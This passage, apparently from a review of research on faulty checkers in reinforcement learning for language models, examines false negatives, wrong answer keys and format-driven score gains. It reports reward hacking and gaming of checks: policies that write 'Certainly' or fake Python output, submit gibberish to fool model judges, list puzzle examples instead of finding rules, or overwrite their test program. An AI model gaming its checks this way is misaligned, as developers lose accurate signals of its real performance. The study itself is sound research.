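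*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from advanced mathematics. A rule-based comparison failed to match −4in with −4ni, partly because the key's LaTeX set the i in upright type. It also failed to match two copies of the same infinite product, one indexed by n and the other by m. The policy can't tell from the question which letter the key uses. These rejections are systematic, since the same answer fails every time, but to the policy they resemble random ones. It can't learn to avoid them, so they continue throughout training.

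Aggarwal and colleagues also measured the effect on training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two collections of problems, using either Math-Verify or GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, as the checker. The collections were DeepScaleR and their own Principia Collection, which has about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The table shows average scores on a range of mathematics and science tests, and scores on the 2024 AIME, where every answer is a whole number.

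| Training problems | Checker | Average score | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.31% | 12.5% |
| DeepScaleR | Math-Verify | 28.67% | 23.02% |
| DeepScaleR | GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45% | 24.17% |
| Principia Collection | Math-Verify | 16.30% | 5.52% |
| Principia Collection | GPT-OSS-120B | 31.80% | 22.71% |

The choice of checker changed scores by less than two points when the training problems had answers that were easy to check. When the answers were complicated, using Math-Verify removed most of the benefit of training, and the model scored lower on the AIME than it had before training. Difficult notation in the test can't explain the low AIME score, because the answers are whole numbers, which are easy to compare.

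However, Math-Verify also accepted wrong answers to problems of this kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false negatives. Aggarwal and colleagues collected cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about an answer, and kept the 168 on which two human annotators gave the same verdict. Their figures imply that Math-Verify had rejected 70 equivalent answers and accepted 88 that weren't equivalent. The researchers had sampled equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so these counts don't show which error was more common in training. The comparison also favours GPT-OSS-120B, because the researchers had used it to write the problems and the answer keys. False negatives don't reward wrong answers, so false positives may have contributed more to the drop on the AIME.

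Rejections also do more harm when they are concentrated on hard problems. The sums in the arithmetic task were all of one kind, so a layout the policy learned on easy sums also worked on hard ones. In mathematics and science, harder questions often have answers that are harder to compare. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers in general science, a much smaller share than in mathematics. A policy trained with such a checker gets most of its signal from problems with simple answers and improves mainly on those. The results from Xu and colleagues fit this account, since the largest loss was on questions with hard-to-check answers and the models did about as well on most others.

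## Training when wrong answers are accepted

A policy can avoid a false negative by writing its correct answer differently, but it still has to find that answer. A false positive lets the policy earn the reward for a wrong answer, and the checker's error rate rises as the policy produces more such answers.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse false positives mathematically. They assume a fixed checker that never rejects a correct answer, and they follow the average direction of training. Under these assumptions,

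true accuracy = share of answers accepted × (1 − share of accepted answers that are wrong)

Training increases only the share of answers that the checker accepts. For example, a checker might accept 60% of answers at first, with 10% of those wrong, and later accept 80%, with 40% of those wrong. The training reward would have risen by 20 percentage points, while true accuracy would have fallen from 54% to 48%.

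Wrong answers that the checker accepts influence each update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so an increase in their share can lead to further increases. This need not happen, because an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour correct answers over the wrong ones that the checker accepts.

### Approximate answers and trigger words

Egashira and colleagues tested false positives on the same sums of decimals they used for false negatives. Some of their checkers accepted any answer within a set percentage of the right one, and others accepted any response that contained a particular word.

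| Wrong answers the checker accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those within 100% of the right answer | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Those in responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those in responses containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models solved about 21% and 16% of the problems before training, so the loose tolerances and "Certainly" still allowed some improvement. This improvement stopped early, in what Egashira and colleagues call a plateau, once the checker was accepting almost every response.

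The plateaus may overstate how much arithmetic the models learned. Untrained Qwen already scored 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, so some of its gain from training may have come from more consistent output. OLMo lost some ability when trained with the 10% tolerance, solving 70.4% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, down from 75.8% before training.

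The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like Python code and then made up its output, since nothing ran the code. The same patterns appeared in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

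A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers can still do more harm in training. Egashira and colleagues cut the range of accepted answers in half, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The likely reason is that with a two-sided range, a policy that makes small mistakes is most likely to land inside the range by aiming for the right answer. If the right answer is 1,000 and the checker accepts 1,000 to 1,100, the same policy earns more reward by aiming above 1,000.

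### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage to explain why one word caused a plateau and another caused a collapse. They calculate each response's advantage using an accurate checker, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means responses with the trigger are correct more often than the others.

Suppose a group has four correct and four wrong rollouts. With an accurate checker, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Four of the eight rollouts contain the trigger word. The table compares a trigger word that usually appears in correct rollouts to one that usually appears in wrong ones.

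| | Word found mostly in correct answers | Word found mostly in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts with the word | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Correct rollouts without it | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conditional advantage | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average advantage from the faulty checker, with the word | +0.77 | +0.38 |
| Average advantage from the faulty checker, without it | −0.77 | −0.38 |

Training with the faulty checker makes both words more common. The policy moves towards a way of answering that is right 75% of the time in one case and 25% of the time in the other.

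The researchers then tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, training OLMo once with each. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of responses. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
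| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that came with correct answers spread and caused plateaus, even when they were rare at first. Phrases that came with wrong answers caused collapses if they were common, but rare ones tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

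Gupta and Joshi summarise the result by saying that the loss follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. That product doesn't rank these four runs correctly, because "let me verify" has a negative product and the best result. Treating the two factors separately is safer. To calculate conditional advantage, a developer also needs an accurate checker for at least a sample of responses.

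How reliably a trigger works also matters. When the trigger "python" was rewarded 80% of the time instead of always, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. One explanation is that a policy able to solve more than 80% of the problems gets more reward by solving them than by using the trigger. If the trigger always works, solving problems can't yield more reward than using it.

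One grading error can also change the effect of another. In one experiment, a checker accepted anything containing "Certainly" but rejected everything in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, rarely wrote "Certainly", and still learned the arithmetic after a delay. OLMo collapsed under the same rules.

### Training against model judges

A policy can find triggers that nobody planted in the judging model. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems, using Math-Verify to mark the answers and a small language model to recheck the ones Math-Verify rejected. They tried this judge before and after the fine-tuning that made it more accurate but, in some ways, easier to fool.

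The policy's average score on six math tests peaked at 57.3% with the original judge, 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge, and 55.0% with Math-Verify alone. To find out why the fine-tuned judge did worse than the original, the researchers regularly had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned judge's rewards rose sharply but GPT-4o's marks did not, and they fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text.

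The original judge was also easy to fool in a direct test, but the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to find it. If so, a judge that isn't exploited in one training run may still be exploited by a more capable policy. With a judge that gives verdicts without writing out its reasoning, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's marks throughout training.

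Gupta and Joshi describe two more severe failures. In the run that led Zhao and colleagues to study empty responses, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock phrase. In another experiment, policies trained on MATH problems collapsed in 5 of 10 repeated runs, mostly to empty responses, and the behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance can affect whether a policy finds an exploit early enough for training to reinforce it.

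A model can also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. Six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of them began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

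A checker without a language model can also be exploited. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

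To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties, so that a real rule would still work but a list would fail. GPT-5 nano passed the original check with a list or something equivalent on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, and GPT-5 on 4. Across all the models, more than 90% of these answers came from the harder half of the puzzles, which suggests that models fall back on listing when they can't find the rule.

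Older GPT models and the Ministral models never did this, and Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR. The comparison is weak evidence because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also produced no lists.

Their training experiment is more convincing. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the checker used for training. With the original checker, the reward kept rising after about step 250, but the reward the model would have earned from a checker that used the renamed puzzles levelled off. By step 500, the gap between the two rewards was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy trained with the second checker, the gap stayed near zero. The flawed checker therefore caused the listing in this run, though it stalled the model's progress rather than reversing it.

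### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some false positives raise the training reward but have little effect on what the policy learns. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 of the MBPP exercises, whose original tests accept many faulty programs. Five runs used those tests, and another five used extra tests instead, about 105 per exercise. Each run lasted 400 steps.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. But on 292 exercises that neither group had trained on, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Two other small models also showed no large loss.

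Training gave the policy some incentive to write faulty programs, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests. Some of those failures were errors in the extra tests. Still, the share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. On the exercise that supplied the most lasting errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different.

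This is probably because no single habit exploits these tests. A bug that passes one exercise's tests usually doesn't help on the next, whereas opening with "Certainly" works on every sum.

The experiment doesn't show that leaky tests are safe in general. Both groups improved by less than three points on new MBPP exercises, so there was little improvement for the errors to reduce. On new exercises with leaky tests, the models trained with the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the other group, but five exercises account for 60% of that gap. Continuing training to 800 steps didn't increase the share of false positives, but Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

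A developer who watched only the training reward couldn't have told this leak from a harmful one. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a checker gives the same marks in two cases, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong, then the problems, responses, marks and updates follow the same pattern in both. No monitoring program that uses only these records can tell the cases apart. The proof doesn't cover someone who reads the responses and finds a bare symbol marked as a correct answer, because it assumes that the monitor has no other information about correctness.

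### Right answers from unsound reasoning

If a developer wants valid reasoning as well as right answers, accepting a right answer reached by a faulty argument is also a false positive. The vertical line with zero gradient in Sangwin's study is an example.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for final answers alone. They then found six kinds of flaw in the reasoning behind its correct answers. The model might test a few cases and claim that a rule holds for all numbers, or cancel the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In what they call a miracle step, a confused derivation suddenly arrives at the right result.

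The flaws greatly affect how capable the model looks. In 1,024 attempts per problem, it reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the 2024 AIME problems. It reached the right answer through sound reasoning at least once on only 26.7%, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Miracle steps may come from memory. The researchers had the model answer each problem without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This is a correlation, as Mang and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't establish that the model had memorised the answers.

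When they instead rewarded reasoning that met a list of criteria for each problem, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, so the reward affects how the model reasons. But this compares two kinds of training, and doesn't show that rewarding answers made unsound reasoning more common than it was before training.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers makes sound reasoning more common. They prove that, when groups of rollouts are large, GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive average advantage if it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. For example, if half the rollouts reason soundly, and 90% of those reach the right answer compared with 30% of the rest, the sound rollouts have an average advantage of about +0.61 and the unsound ones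 about −0.61.

This is the earlier argument about J, applied to reasoning. For example, an answer checker that wrongly rejects 10% of sound reasoning and wrongly accepts 30% of unsound reasoning has a J of 0.6. The argument has the same weakness here, because it averages over every kind of unsound reasoning. If a model can always recall the answer to a problem, but its sound derivation succeeds only 90% of the time, training favours recall. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce faulty reasoning in such cases.

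Their experiments support the claim on hard problems. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by RLVR, and used a smaller DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. The original model caught up given enough attempts when they counted only final answers. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on easier tests and absent on a test with many physics problems.

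Rewarding correct answers can therefore improve reasoning on average but leave many arguments faulty. In a training run by Wen and colleagues, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the earliest steps. After 180 steps, the model answered many of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial share of its reasoning was still flawed. Further training on those questions would do little to correct the flaws, because a group of attempts that are all correct produces no update.

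## Training on wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key makes a checker reject the correct answer and accept one particular wrong answer every time the problem comes up in training.

### Keys the policy can and can't match

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the divisibility problem, whose answer is 1/2. Five answer correctly, two count the number 12 twice and answer 7/12, and one leaves 12 out and answers 5/12. The table shows each rollout's advantage under the correct answer key and two wrong ones.

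| Answer | Rollouts | Key is 1/2 (right) | Key is 7/12 | Key is 5/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 7/12 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 5/12 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0 |

If the key is 7/12, training makes double counting more likely. If the key is 5/7, no rollout matches it, so all eight get the same reward and the policy doesn't change, which wastes the problem.

For this group, the key of 7/12 rejects every correct answer and accepts two of the three wrong ones, so J is 1 − 2/3 − 1, or about −0.67. With the key of 5/7, J is 0.

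*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) calls a wrong key active if the policy can produce the keyed answer and inactive if it can't. This is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any answer some small probability. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the keyed answer turns up in the rollouts.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 competition problems, with some of the answer keys replaced by either inactive or active keys. Inactive keys were strings the model was unlikely to write, and active keys were wrong answers from the model's own rollouts. The table gives the average score on six math tests. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8%.

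| Share of keys replaced | Inactive wrong keys | Active wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Active keys did more harm at every level, though the difference was less than two points at levels from 30% to 70%. The difference was larger on three tests of science and general knowledge, at 4 to 8 points up to the 70% level and 26 points at 90%. The experiment is harsher than training on ordinary wrong keys, because Yang and colleagues took the active keys from wrong answers the policy was giving at that point in training. A stored key stays the same, and the policy may stop giving the answer that matches it.

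The model still improved a great deal with 70% of its keys wrong. Early in training, with half the keys wrong, its most common answer became correct more often on the wrongly keyed problems too, at about the same pace as on the others. Yang and colleagues explain this by the skills that problems share, since a model that learns to count properly on one problem will count better on the next. Their analysis predicts that correct answers gain ground on wrongly keyed problems as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

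critical share = γC / (γC + W)

where C and W are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly keyed problems, and γ measures how much learning carries over from one to the other. If C and W are equal and γ is one half, the critical share is one third.

The analysis assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong answer in the key. This assumption fails if that wrong answer is the mistake the model usually makes.

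### Keys made from a model's mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied keys of this kind. They started from labels that other researchers had built in 2025 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the DeepScaleR problems, and that were supposedly all wrong. When those researchers trained the same model on these labels, its MATH-500 score came within 5% of its score after training on correct labels.

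Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists using Math-Verify, and had GPT-5 judge the labels that still seemed wrong. This removed 16.4% of the set. The set had included false negatives, some because the original key listed only one of several right answers and others because the original checker missed an equivalent form.

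The cleaned set had 12,769 problems. A hand check of 100 of GPT-5's judgments found no errors, though a few correct labels could remain. If the true share of correct labels were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more only about 1% of the time.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on different mixtures of correct and wrong answer keys and tested it on MATH-500 and two years each of the AIME and AMC. Compared with training on correct keys alone, its average score was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points lower with 100%. The model trained on 100% wrong keys scored 8.6 points lower on MATH-500 and 11.4 points lower on the AIME, and did no better than a model rewarded for putting anything in a box.

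The model trained only on wrong keys still scored slightly higher than the untrained model on a single attempt, but up to 6.1 points lower with several attempts per problem. Its responses were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens (word pieces) on the AIME, compared with 1,343 after training on correct keys.

The model's average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones. Zhu and Kang describe a loop in which the model is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make and stops trying alternatives. The high reward is partly a result of the experiment's design, since every wrong key was an answer the model had already given.

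In an extreme case, some developers train without stored answers and treat the model's own most common answer in each group as the key. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained this way improved at first, then deteriorated rapidly after the accuracy of its keys had been falling for some time. Performance stayed stable when the researchers left out the wrong keys, which suggests that those keys caused the deterioration.

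The damage can be hard to see early on. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the majority answers used as keys were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The policy's wrong answers were so varied that few matched a wrong key, so most still correctly received a reward of 0. As a policy settles on one wrong answer, that answer becomes the key and is rewarded.

### Arbitrary keys can also do damage

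Training on arbitrary answer keys can harm a model as well as waste effort. When Zhu and Kang replaced every key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained level, a worse result than training on its own mistakes produced.

They don't test why, but many competition answers are whole numbers, so a rollout will sometimes match a random whole number by luck, whereas it would not produce 5/7 in the divisibility example. In a group of 16, a single lucky match gets an advantage of +3.87, even though the reasoning that led to it has nothing to do with the key. When the key is taken from the model's mistakes, the rewarded rollout is at least an attempt at the problem.

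Yang and colleagues avoided chance matches by replacing some keys with strings the model would hardly ever write, and they always left other keys correct. An arbitrary key is therefore fairly harmless only if the model almost never matches it and other problems provide a reliable training signal.

### Why a correction for noise failed

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO on data with half the answer keys wrong. One was a correction by Cai and colleagues that uses the error rate to adjust the updates. Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on correct keys did.

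The correction assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection. If half the keys are wrong, a correct answer is always rejected on those problems and always accepted on the rest. The overall rejection rate doesn't show which problems have wrong keys, so the correction can't reverse the updates from only those problems.

### Squaring this with "noise is harmless"

Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings of robustness invalid. This is fair for the experiment whose labels they re-checked, but too broad for experiments that reversed marks at random. Plesner and colleagues reversed the marks for 20% of groups, chosen at random each time. A problem that came up repeatedly would therefore be marked correctly about four times in five, so on average training still favoured the correct answer. A problem with a wrong key is marked against the same wrong answer every time it comes up,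 so repetition doesn't correct the error. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sets of results in much the same way.

They also count wrong keys as errors a policy can't exploit. The policy is rewarded for matching a wrong key, but what it learns on one problem usually earns no reward on the next, as with the leaky tests in Zhang's experiment. This is probably why wrong keys lower accuracy gradually and seldom cause the sudden collapses that some triggers cause.

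The measured losses also disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Training with 10% wrong keys lowered scores by 1.5 points, and Lv and colleagues measured a 3.8-point drop on MATH-500 when they reversed the marks on 40% of questions. A run with many wrong keys can look like a success when compared with an untrained model, because the model still learns to present its answers properly, and the loss shows only in comparison with a run that used correct keys.

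### How many keys are wrong

Researchers have found wrong keys in several widely used datasets, including some built by hand.

| Dataset | What the audit found | Date of audit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding test) | 11% of reference solutions wrong | 2023 | Gupta and Joshi |
| PRM800K (marks on individual steps of math solutions) | about 20% of labels wrong | 2024 | Gupta and Joshi |
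| BIRD Mini-Dev (database test) | 161 of 498 items corrected, or 32% | 2025 | Zhu and Kang |
| BIRD training set, random sample | 372 of 600 items wrong, or 62% | 2026 | Zhu and Kang |
| DeepScaleR, problems with supposedly wrong labels | 9.0% of keys omitted a valid answer | 2026 | Zhu and Kang |

These figures don't give a typical rate. Auditors tend to pick datasets they already suspect. The DeepScaleR figure covers only problems where a model's answer didn't match the key, and faulty keys are more common among such problems.

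BIRD asks a model to turn an ordinary question into a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. The checker runs the model's query and the one in the answer key, then compares the results. BIRD's error rates are so high partly because the questions are often ambiguous and the right query depends on how the database stores its data.

Zhu and Kang corrected the 600 sampled training items by hand, with a second person verifying each correction. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. The models trained on the original keys scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on the corrected Mini-Dev test. Human annotators had made these mistakes, so wrong keys can do substantial harm even when they don't come from the model's own answers. The correction method by Cai and colleagues didn't reliably help here either.

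### A model that computed 24 and wrote 48

The best-documented case of a wrong answer key affecting a model's written reasoning is in Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety. While working on a triangle-area problem during training, the model repeatedly derived the correct answer, 24, but then wrote 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and at one point attributed the error to a demon. Its last line of algebra gave 24, but its boxed answer was 48.

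Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing and often saw it on problems with an incorrect training label. On this problem, the model had earned a higher reward for answering 48. Rewarding a response that derived 24 but boxed 48 would have reinforced both the sound algebra and the wrong answer, and other problems would have kept rewarding sound algebra. This would explain how the model could keep the method and still give the wrong answer.

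Anthropic also used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it, and linked the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" for part of the problem statement. Both findings suggest that the model had memorised 48 rather than reached it through an algebra error. Anthropic presents them as support for this interpretation, and they concern a single transcript.

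A feature associated with panic was active during thrashing, but it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress, so it is weak evidence about wrong keys.

The case shows that training on a wrong key can make a model give the wrong answer to a problem even when its working is correct. It can't show how much accuracy the model lost, or whether it got worse at other geometry problems. The amount of thrashing also doesn't indicate how many keys were wrong, because a model that learned to answer 48 without noticing any conflict wouldn't thrash.

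Thrashing also has other causes. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. The company had also seen models thrash over things like variable names in code, where no answer key was involved, so it now attributes the behaviour more broadly to memorised sequences. The drop therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic's answer keys had improved.

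Later figures aren't comparable because they cover broader categories of behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that bursts of frustration during training were substantially more common in Mythos 5 than in Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic was still uncertain of their root cause. It also saw behaviour resembling answer thrashing in deployed copies of Mythos 5 when their reasoning failed repeatedly because of prototype safeguards that altered the model's capabilities as it ran.

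## Whether models learn format at the expense of correctness

The argument that faulty checkers teach models to conform instead of being right has four premises:

1. Checkers reject many correct answers.
2. The rejections depend on the form of the answer.
3. Training moves the policy towards the accepted form.
4. This move leaves the policy with fewer correct answers than it would otherwise give.

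There is strong evidence that checkers reject correct answers, though the rate varies a lot. Math-Verify rejected about 7% of correct answers in mathematics and 53% in general science. Most rejections depend on form, but often on the form of one particular answer key, so the policy has no general rule to learn. When there is a general rule, such as putting the answer in a box, policies usually learn it quickly. It is much less certain whether learning it makes them give fewer correct answers.

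"The model only learned the format" can mean several things. Suppose a model answers 100 problems before and after training, and a strict checker accepts a correct answer only if it is in a box.

| | Correct answers | Correct and in a box | Score from the strict checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 30 | 30% |
| After, if format and correctness both improve | 60 | 58 | 58% |
| After, if only the format improves | 50 | 50 | 50% |
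| After, if format displaces correctness | 45 | 45 | 45% |

The strict score rises in all three cases. Displacement can also be harder to see than in the last row. If the model improves to 55 correct answers but would have reached 60 with a fair checker, conforming to the format has displaced five correct answers.

### Models learn the format early

A model can learn an answer format without a separate reward for it. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes training with a reward of 1 if the text between two answer tags matched the answer key exactly, and 0 otherwise. It reports that the model often produced the tags when prompted, even before training, and quickly learned to produce them reliably.

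Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested whether a model keeps using the answer format it was rewarded for when a user asks for a different one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, and rewarded only correct answers in a box. They tested the model before and after training by asking it to put its answer after four hash marks instead. Before training, 95.45% of its responses had an answer there. In four of five training runs, which differed only in their random seed, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and almost all the responses that ignored the request used a box. In the fifth run, the share rose by 2.5 points.

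The models could still do the arithmetic. When Chang and colleagues rescored the responses with Math-Verify, which reads answers in either format, a mismatch between the trained format and the requested one changed accuracy by only about 0.2 points on average. The models had lost the ability to report answers in the requested format, but this doesn't always happen. An OLMo-2 model trained to answer in one of two common data formats, JSON or XML, still followed requests for the other.

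### Higher scores for the same answers

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a reported improvement can come from where a model writes its answer. Lyu compared four pairs of released models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Each pair consists of a base model and a version of it trained with RLVR on mathematics. Most of the trained versions come from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

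On one science question, the untrained model wrote at the end of its response that the correct answer was B, and the trained model put B in a box. A program that extracts only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right. Lyu ran each of several answer-extraction programs on both models' responses to 500 such questions.

| Where the program looks for the answer | Gain from training |
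|---|---|
| Only in the last box | +30.6 points |
| In a box or an explicit statement in the text (Lyu's own program) | +9.8 points |
| In a box, then for any letter in the text | +1.0 point |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Even the 9.8 points are too high, because Lyu's program missed some answers that the untrained model had written out in full.

Across the comparisons with a clear improvement, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public grading programs and 4.0 with Lyu's. The difference of 18.5 points, or 82% of the larger gain, came from format. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, format's share was 77%. It was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

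Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the programs to tests they weren't built for, so these figures don't describe the gains that developers have published. On a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, format accounted for only 2.1% of the gain (uncertainty range −18.5% to 19.9%). The base model in that pair already boxed nearly every answer when asked. On free-form mathematics problems, both models in the pairs of smaller models also boxed almost every answer, so format added almost nothing to the gain.

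Chang and colleagues found similar inflation on GSM8K, the kind of problem their models had trained on. This time they required the answer to follow four hash marks. Strict scoring counts only answers in that position, while lenient scoring falls back on the last number in the response if no answer follows the marks.

| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
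|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +31.3 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | +13.9 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | +19.9 | +4.1 |

Rewording the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%. On 500 new arithmetic problems, the same model's strict score rose from 1.0% to 98.8% after training, but its lenient score rose only from 98.4% to 98.8%.

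Two people also graded a sample of the two smaller models' GSM8K responses without knowing which came from a trained model. They put the gain in correct answers at 2 to 5 points for Qwen and 2 to 10 for SmolLM2. The sample was so small that the true change could be 20 points or more in either direction, but it was enough to establish that the strict gain was larger than the gain in correct answers.

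Other studies leave open the possibility that training improves more than format. Lyu cites an experiment in which Wang and Heckel first adapted every model to the test's format with a short round of reinforcement learning. The gap between base and trained models then largely disappeared, though the adaptation may have taught the base models more than format. Two other studies cited by Lyu controlled the prompt's format and found that part of the gain remained. In an experiment that trained a model on a single problem, a reward for format alone recovered most of the gain, as Lyu notes, but some of the gain went beyond format, as Chang and colleagues note.

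Some researchers reward format on purpose because they have no answer keys. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes training with a reward based only on a solution's layout and length. It calls correct format a necessary condition for an accurate answer. A strict checker does require correct format to give credit, but an answer in the wrong place can still be correct.

### Gains from random rewards

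In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards that did not depend on correctness. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. According to Lyu, rewarding the model merely for producing a boxed answer raised the score by 13.8 points.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so clipping never limits its increase, but it does stop its decrease at 0.72. A word with a probability of 0.02 is limited in both directions, to between 0.016 and 0.024. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, so on balance the likely words become likelier.

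Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions that are equally good on average. GRPO came to favour whichever action was more likely at the start. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, behaved as expected.

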